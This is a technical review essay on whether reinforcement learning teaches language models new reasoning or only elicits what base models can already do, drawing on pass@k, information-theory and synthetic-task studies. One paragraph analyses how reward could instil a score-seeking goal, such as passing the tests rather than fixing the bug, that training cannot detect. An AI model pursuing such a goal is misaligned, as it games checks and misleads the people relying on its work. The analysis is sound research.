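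If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and so is the sum. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this gives the model nothing to learn from on the problems where it most needs new ways of reasoning. A KL term would still act on such a group, but only to pull the model back toward the reference model. With a success rate of 0.001, all 16 attempts fail 98.4 percent of the time, and for the 100-step task above, they fail 99.96 percent of the time.

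Rewards with several parts can hide a lack of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags, as well as for answering correctly. A group without a single correct answer could therefore still produce an update, but it would only teach formatting.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards any problem on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. This step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filtering makes better use of each update, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

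A curriculum can help with those. In the example above, a 10-step version of the task has a success rate of 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, so nearly every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. Suppose training on short tasks raises the success rate per step to 0.99 and the improvement carries over to longer tasks. The model will then complete the 100-step task 37 percent of the time, even though it may never have been rewarded on a task that long. This would explain why, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, some tasks became learnable only after training on easier ones. Cursor also gave Composer 2 more of the harder tasks as training went on, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns in the rollouts.

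Some curricula supplement reward with worked solutions. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each mathematics problem to find the problems at the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. The resulting models could solve more problems within 256 attempts than their base models. But the stronger model's solutions had supplied some of the missing reasoning, so this is not good evidence about what reward can do alone.

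### Where the conditioning picture fails

The Bayesian result assumes a fixed penalty, a fixed reference model and training that reaches the optimum. Developers often drop or relax the penalty. *DAPO* omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Without the penalty, every distribution over correct answers is equally good under the training objective, including one concentrated on answers the base model would very rarely produce.

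The KL penalty may still be useful in long runs. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it on models that handle images and text. The unpenalized model learned faster at first, but later lost some of its knowledge and got worse at reasoning. The penalized model kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout.

Even without a KL term, training can limit how far a model moves from its starting point. GRPO clips its updates, so it stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set factor in one round of updates. With the usual limit of 20 percent, as *DAPO* notes, a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to about 0.012. This limits how fast the probability changes but not how far, because the next round starts from 0.012, and after 25 such rounds the probability could be 0.95. Stopping a run early also keeps the model near its starting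 point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats both clipping and early stopping as implicit KL penalties. It does not expect the exact Bayesian result to hold for them, but argues that such results are only suggestive about real training anyway.

Other developers keep the KL penalty but change the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate the objective in long runs, so the model changed less and less. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent version of the model. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps, dividing R1-Zero's training into 26 stretches.

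In theory, moving the reference is still conditioning, but with stronger evidence. If each round reaches its optimum, two rounds with β = 0.1 end at the same place as one round with β = 0.05 (the right-hand column of the table above). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping the original one and lowering β on a matching schedule. Resetting worked better even though both methods have the same theoretical optimum, so the outcome also depends on the path training takes. The experiment used a learned reward model, which is reliable only in some regions, and resetting kept the trained model near regions where earlier rounds had gone well.

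One reason is that the model learns only from what it currently produces. Suppose the earlier base model, which prefers substitution to elimination by three to one, simply stores an adjustable score for each method. The optimum would preserve that ratio, but gradient updates don't. Substitution appears in more of the successful attempts, so its score rises faster and the gap widens, until elimination may stop appearing. *DAPO* reports a similar narrowing in experiments with standard GRPO, where the attempts at some problems became nearly identical. Learning from current output can also widen what a model does, because each new skill changes which solutions it is likely to find next.

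The most important departure from the formula is generalization. In the formula, outputs on a prompt that never earns reward keep their base probabilities. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on 10-step tasks can change what it does on 100-step ones. This could lead a model to combine skills in ways its base model would almost never have sampled, or it could just spread a useful habit.

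Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an example of what looks like a habit in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and added an adapter with 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They trained only these numbers, using reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, and the model then solved 91 percent of separate test problems. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper puts the untrained model at 76 percent in one place and 88.2 in another. The gain is clearer on MATH500, a benchmark of harder problems, where training the 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6 to 74.6 and training all the parameters raised it to 78.2.

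Thirteen trained parameters can't store a new body of mathematics, so the frozen weights must already have held nearly everything the model needed. This is strong evidence of elicitation for this model and these problems. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed larger updates for the same task.

### One bit per rollout

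When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers by supervised fine-tuning, the model reached only 83 percent. They attribute this to the amount of information in a written solution, which is more than a tiny adapter can hold and includes much about wording that doesn't affect the answer. A pass/fail grade contains at most one bit, so *k* attempts at a prompt yield at most *k* bits, but all of them are about whether the attempts succeeded.

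Toby Ord starts from the same count in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and is much less optimistic. A token of pretraining text can give a model up to 16 bits of information early in training, and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. A rollout of 10,000 tokens with a pass/fail reward gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a grade receives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

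Even one bit is a best case, which requires a success rate of 50 percent. At a success rate *p*, the average information in a grade is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001 this is about 0.011 bits, and for the untrained model on the 100-step task it is about 0.0004 bits. A success at a rate of 0.001 provides around 10 bits, but the hundreds of failures before it provide almost none.

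Ord notes several reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers, including that a grader can give partial credit and that information about whether a task succeeded is usually more valuable than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the shortage of information will make models narrower, so that they get very good at what developers train them on but gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with more pretraining. He cites as a precedent DeepMind's board-game agents, one of which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

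Measurements on real runs suggest that reward can provide only a little information, but enough for large gains. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which can provide at most 320,000 bits. An adapter with 3 million parameters learned as well from this as the full model did. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Over that run, its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

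*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, tries to explain such gains. It accepts the ceiling but argues that a few bits are enough when all of them concern the task. It cites as evidence that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. This comparison is confounded, because policy gradients also learn from failed rollouts.

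The essay concedes much to the elicitation account. If reinforcement learning can supply only a few bits, it works only when the starting model is already a few bits away from success, and it could never teach a model language from nothing. The essay gives this as the reason developers now put so much effort into "mid-training", which is continued pretraining on text that resembles the coming tasks. But a few bits can still change behavior a lot, because a small change to a large model's parameters can greatly alter its outputs.

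The one-bit count also fits mathematics better than agentic work, where tool output influences the actions that training reinforces. If an agent discovers from an error message that a function needs a third argument, and then succeeds, the update makes the correct call more likely in that context and perhaps in others. The weights could gain more than one bit of information about the world this way, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

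Separately, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, that compute for reinforcement learning has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in the compute a model uses when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls his framing useful but the data on reinforcement learning thin. Low information per rollout wouldn't explain such poor returns by itself. If this kind of training were always 10,000 times less efficient, each improvement would take 10,000 times as much compute, but the next tenfold increase in compute would bring as large a gain as before. Returns would fall off faster only if efficiency kept getting worse, which might happen as rollouts get longer.

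### What a few bits can specify

A shortage of bits matters most for knowledge that can't be compressed. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so learning 10,000 of them takes about 330,000 bits, slightly more than the whole mathematics run that Thinking Machines described could provide. If a base model didn't know a language's vocabulary or a programming library's details, pass/fail grades alone could not realistically teach them.

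Many useful skills are much shorter than that. "Substitute the answer back into the equation" takes a few words to state, and a model that learns to do this every time may solve many more problems. An unfamiliar algorithm might also take only a few lines. The ceiling limits how much a model can learn from reward, but what it learns may still be new to the model. DeepMind's Go agents became stronger than any human player through reinforcement learning over a very large number of games. For a skill that is short but absent from the base model, the bigger obstacle is usually producing the first success.

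Goals may take fewer bits still. Picking out one character from a million that a model can already simulate takes about 20 bits. Base models are trained on a great deal of text about tests, scores and people who care about them, so "get the highest score" probably takes few bits to specify. Even a severe limit on new skills would therefore leave plenty of room for goals to change. Proponents of the elicitation account could reasonably point out that a goal made from concepts the base model already has is still partly inherited. But the persona selection model depends on goals belonging to the Assistant or another persona, and such a goal need not belong to any.

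Reward favors one goal over another only if the two lead to different results in training, so a model isn't likely to learn a goal just because it is easy to specify. If a model that wants to fix the user's bug and a model that wants to pass the tests would write the same code on every training task, no number of graded rollouts could show which one training had produced.

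## Capability evidence from repeated sampling

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities by letting its base model attempt the same problems many times. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training probably just made success more frequent. Most experiments of this kind use small open models and favor the elicitation account. A few do not favor it, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters count as a solution.

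### How two curves can cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate, so experimenters generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ would give 0.67, and on average this shortcut comes out too low. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

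Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it solves seven of them 80 percent of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Training made a single attempt eleven times as likely to succeed, but it also lost three problems, which only shows after 24 attempts.

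### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions that other groups had trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. Each model made up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt.

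The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

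An average can hide problems that only the trained model solves, so we need to compare which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, a starting model solved 23, including all but one of the 20 that its trained version solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a held-out part of Omni-MATH and in MATH500.

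| Model | Omni-MATH, *k* = 1 | Omni-MATH, *k* = 256 | MATH500, *k* = 1 | MATH500, *k* = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

As training continued, the model could solve fewer problems in 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues' claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large *k* is stronger than their results support. They compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at *k* = 256. Three were also very slightly ahead on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. The base model was roughly tied with them at 256 attempts and might have overtaken them with more.

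Less random sampling explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, this closed only part of the gap between them. Adding a weak KL penalty left the score on one attempt similar but made the score on 128 attempts much lower. This is surprising, since in theory the penalty should preserve the relative frequency of correct solutions. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since a run of 450 steps with 128 problems per step goes through a set of 2,000 problems about 29 times.

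### Can the base model predict the trained model's reasoning?

Yue and colleagues had a second argument, based on perplexity. For a response with *T* tokens, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)),

where *x* is the problem and P is the probability that the base model gives to each token. A low value means that the base model finds the text easy to predict. They took two AIME problems and collected 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

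The perplexity test is weak because it used only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a few rare but decisive steps. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.9 to every token in a 1,000-token solution, for a perplexity of 1.11. If three of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, perplexity rises only to 1.13, yet the model would make those three choices together once in a billion attempts. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even though repeated sampling would almost never find it.

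DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model gains them. However, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't create new reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't separate the abilities it gained there from those its much larger base model already had.

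### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time, so a high pass@1024 on AIME doesn't by itself show that a model can do the mathematics.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give examples of lucky answers. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, misplaced the center and still got the correct answer, 480.

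Their remedy, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by *DAPO*'s recipe, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought three times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva.

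Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning that the grader never checks. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the lower chance for unsound reasoning, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1, these are about 1.42 and −0.16, so training favors sound reasoning. But the argument only covers reasoning that the model already produces some of the time, and a proponent of the elicitation account could accept all of it.

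The experiment is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that 1,024 attempts often contained no sound solution. But that result depends heavily on the judge, whose instructions list missing steps as an error. It may have rejected correct but terse solutions, which a base model may well write more often. Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand and got a different result. After removing AIME 2024 problems that were easy to guess, they examined the hardest ones that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. They used a smaller Qwen model and very few problems, so their result doesn't refute Wen and colleagues, but it makes the judge's verdicts less certain.

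Coding would be a better test of this, since passing a good set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. In the conference version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning extends what models can solve in both coding and mathematics. The earlier version also cites an NVIDIA model, AceReason-Nemotron, which stayed ahead of its starting model on recent coding problems up to 1,024 attempts. These results are harder to dismiss than the AIME results.

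### Longer training and a curriculum

The crossing may also have occurred because most of the runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), also from NVIDIA, made this argument and trained for longer on a wider range of tasks. It reported progress on some tasks that its starting model never solved. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers suspected that earlier experiments, which often trained on mathematics alone, had stopped before real exploration could begin. They found new reasoning patterns in their own model but acknowledged that it too had lost some pass@k coverage. Evidently, a model can learn to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others in the same run.

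The curriculum experiments by Cai and colleagues showed larger gains. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

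Since a stronger model's written solutions were part of the curriculum, the runs with ordinary reinforcement learning say more about what reward can do alone. They vary a great deal:

| Starting model and benchmark | Pass@256 before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
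| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |

Reinforcement learning with reward alone tripled Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, slightly outperforming the curriculum, but it reduced the number of MATH500 problems Llama could solve by a quarter. Reinforcement learning therefore does not consistently narrow or broaden what a model can solve.

However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with one attempt in this experiment. The setup, perhaps a short limit on answer length or strict formatting, probably hid part of what the models could do. If so, some of the gain at 256 attempts may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

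### Composer 2

These are all small models working on self-contained problems. The best published counterexample from a large agentic run is Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that both average and best-of-K performance (the best result among *K* attempts) on held-out tasks and CursorBench rose during reinforcement learning. Cursor infers that training improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as reweighting those it already had. Rush goes further in *A technical report on Composer 2*, saying the result suggests that the model is "learning new solution paths".

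This inference needs a large *K*, and Cursor doesn't give the value of *K* in its account of the curves. In the ten-problem example above, the trained model leads by 0.70 to 0.34 after eight attempts, even though it can solve fewer problems than its base model. Best-of-8 would have risen along with the average even in a run that taught the model nothing new.

The curves also start only after Cursor's continued pretraining and fine-tuning, and Cursor describes no comparison with an untuned base model at large *K*. If the curves rise at large *K*, that would be evidence that reinforcement learning added something to the model it started from, but it would not measure the difference from the original pretrained model.

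There are reasons to expect less narrowing in Cursor's run, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result on these grounds. The run never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas the longest run by Yue and colleagues made 29 passes over its prompts. Cursor's model also received feedback from tools during each attempt, and Yue and colleagues say that interacting with an environment over many turns might take a model beyond its base.

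### Improvement from random rewards

Some striking evidence for elicitation comes from training with rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of this improvement must have come from something the model could already do.

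The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- Clipping could favor existing habits. The usual 20 percent cap holds back rare tokens, but a token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.08. Random updates might then strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in a code-like style.
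- The model may have memorized the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH500, against 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may respond better to random rewards. Proponents of this view calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

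*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the first explanation and finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It also notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged that similarity between MATH's training and validation problems may have caused contamination.

A more recent experiment makes it harder to attribute all of these results to Qwen's test data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction apparently prompts useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

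Contamination affects both sides of the debate. A base model that has memorized an answer can recover it within a few hundred attempts, which makes its coverage look too broad. Training can also make the model recall the answer more reliably, which looks like better reasoning. Many experiments in this literature use Qwen models and MATH500, so results on newer problems deserve more weight.

### Getting more out of the base model

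Pass@k gives the base model an advantage it would lack in use, because a grader picks out the successful attempt. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a base model with no further training could match an RL-trained one when each gives a single final answer, with no grader.

Their method samples from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α (they used α = 4) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low-temperature sampling instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose the first step *a* leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while the first step *b* leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent starts with *a* only 16 percent of the time, because *b* is likelier as a first step. Sampling from the power distribution produces *a*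 61 percent of the time, because *a* leads to the likeliest complete solution.

Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for long responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen earlier point. A formula based on the model's own probabilities determines whether the new version replaces the old one. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next block. On MATH500 this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

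| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

In the first row, lowering the temperature alone accounts for two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling accounts for 87 percent. This is better evidence of elicitation than a crossing at *k* = 256, because the base model's probabilities were enough to find most of the good answers. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage over many attempts.

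The coding comparisons are less impressive than they look because Karan and Du trained the GRPO models only on mathematics. The Phi run also seems to have gone badly, since it made the model worse at coding and barely changed its MATH500 score. That accounts for much of the 59.8-point difference in the last row.

Later work has made power sampling faster, but the method may not help much on harder problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution and matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons, at 7 to 40 times the speed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0 percent, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.1 percent from always taking the most likely token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8 percent, compared with 9.6 and 13.3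 percent for those two methods. Power sampling also produced more responses that ended in repetition or without an answer.

This could mean that the base model's most likely solutions to hard problems are often wrong, in which case training has to make better ones more likely. The sampler could also be at fault. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the standard method wastes most of its revisions on places where the model has only one plausible next step, and explores too little where it has several.

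### Longer thinking

Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about a related question, how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from thinking longer when they answer. Ord argues that reinforcement learning has helped largely by making long reasoning productive, so much of the gain requires spending more on compute with each use. Epoch AI considers the data thin and questions how long the extra cost will last.

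Longer thinking explains little of the accuracy gain in Karan and Du's experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses averaged 600 tokens before GRPO and 671 after it, while its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.6 to 78.5 percent. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew much longer over its training, and Ord's argument is stronger for a run like that.

Response length also complicates pass@k, which counts attempts regardless of how long they are. If a base model writes 1,000 tokens per attempt and its trained version writes 10,000, a comparison at *k* = 100 gives the trained model ten times as much text. Giving the base model 1,000 attempts would make the totals equal, but the trained model could still correct an earlier mistake 6,000 tokens into an attempt, while the base model's separate attempts couldn't build on one another.

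Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether the base model could already do it. Yue and colleagues found base-model solutions to hard AIME problems in which the model rejected an impossible result and tried again, so it could already do some checking. Those solutions were only about 1,000 tokens long. Sustaining such checking over 100,000 tokens may just require more reliability, like the 100-step tasks discussed earlier, or it may require methods for organizing work that the base model would practically never produce.

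### What a thousand failures can establish

If a base model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but the failures don't show how far below. The true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and if it is one in a thousand, solving the problem after training would be a poor example of a new ability. Lists of solved problems are uncertain for the same reason, because a model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average will fail all 1,024 about 37 percent of the time. On a 30-problem benchmark, a single lucky success moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

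Larger values of *k* would help, but they take a lot of compute for the tasks that matter most here. At 200,000 tokens per rollout, 1,024 attempts at one agentic task would produce about 205 million tokens. Evaluators would also have to reset the environment for each attempt and give the base model enough help with the tool syntax that it doesn't fail for trivial reasons.

The experiments also involved little training by the standards of large developers. The longest GRPO run in the table from Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which itself dates from early 2025. The GRPO run started from a much smaller model and trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems, so the model had few chances to learn a skill on one kind of task and use it on another. A group of attempts that all fail provides no reward signal, and a small model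 trained on a fixed set of problems will keep failing the same ones.

In short runs on small models, the crossing is real and fairly common, and it supports the elicitation account for those runs. It is much weaker evidence about runs with millions of rollouts and tasks that get harder as the model improves. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base can do.

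## Capability evidence from tasks with known starting knowledge

Outsiders, and often the developers themselves, don't know exactly what text a large base model was pretrained on. If a model solves an olympiad problem after reinforcement learning, it may have learned a method or become better at recalling one from an old forum post. Some experimenters avoid this problem by inventing tasks that appear in no training text. They teach a model the separate skills a task needs, but not how to combine them, and test whether it can learn the combination from reward alone. In most of these experiments it can, as long as it already gets some of the simpler combinations right.

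### Nesting two functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, `func_15` puts every character in angled quotation marks, so ab becomes «a»«b». `func_16` deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so aab becomes ab.

To predict the output of `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, a model has to apply the inner function first, which gives ab, and then the outer one, which gives «a»«b». In the opposite order it would get «a»«a»«b», because once the quotation marks are in place no two neighboring characters are the same. A model could therefore apply each function perfectly on its own and still fail when they are nested.

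The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the functions one at a time through rejection fine-tuning. It saw their definitions and worked out outputs step by step. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it had to store each function in its weights. They then ran reinforcement learning on nested pairs of functions, showing only the functions' names and rewarding only the correct final string. The pairs used some of the 25 functions and the tests used the rest, so the model had practiced the test functions only one at a time.

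After this training the model solved 64 percent of the test pairs. It also solved 27 percent of problems with three nested functions and about 15 percent of those with four, although it had never trained on anything deeper than two. Yuan and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 1 percent for four functions. For three, they give it as near zero in one place and 5 percent in another. There are 390,625 ways to nest four functions chosen from 25, so the model can't have memorized the combinations and must have learned a procedure that works for functions in general.

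Supervised training on the same pairs did much worse. In each of several rounds, the model generated solutions and Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the correct ones. It reached only 15 percent on test pairs and never more than 2.6 percent on three functions.

Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't help much with nested functions either, though it raised accuracy on single functions to about 90 percent. If nesting only required getting every step right, the model should have solved 0.9² = 81 percent of pairs and 73 percent of triples, but it solved fewer than 25 percent of pairs and almost no triples. Yuan and colleagues had another model sort the errors on triples. More than half of the answers from the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and most failures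 were mistakes in applying a single function.

### Whether the model had lost the ability to nest

Although the functions were new to Llama, it had already seen nested function calls, which appear in almost any computer program. Every example in the first stage of training involved a single function, so the model may also have learned to answer any such prompt by describing one function and stopping. In that case, reinforcement learning on pairs would have partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. The errors fit this explanation quite well, because a model with that habit would be expected to ignore the outer function.

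A transfer experiment points the same way. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 2 × 3 + 7 to make 13. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both Countdown and the string task, after which it solved about 17 percent of three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35 percent with no further Countdown training, compared with about 20 percent for reinforcement learning on single string functions. What the model learned from the nested functions was evidently not specific to strings. It could be a new general skill, or a habit of working through problems in stages, which pretraining had surely already made available.

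Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what models learn from training on Countdown itself. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that the trained models could handle more numbers than in training and trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on trees with most of the calculations on the right. If training had simply recovered a general ability to combine calculations, we might expect performance to be more even across tree shapes.

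Yuan and colleagues' strongest argument that training taught the model a new skill comes from repeated sampling. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as base models often do on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, which they call clear evidence of a new skill.

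However, a widening gap can also come from training that makes rare successes more common. Suppose training raises a problem's success rate from 0.0001 to 0.001. With one attempt, the two models are almost equal. With 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves the problem 63 percent of the time and the starting model 10 percent of the time, a gap of 53 points. With 30,000 attempts, the gap shrinks to 5 points. The experiment does show that sampling the starting model 1,024 times can't replace the training, but the starting model may still have had some chance of solving these problems.

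### Sharper steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for gains on long problems: the model just gets better at each step. These gains multiply over a long chain, as in the 100-step task discussed earlier.

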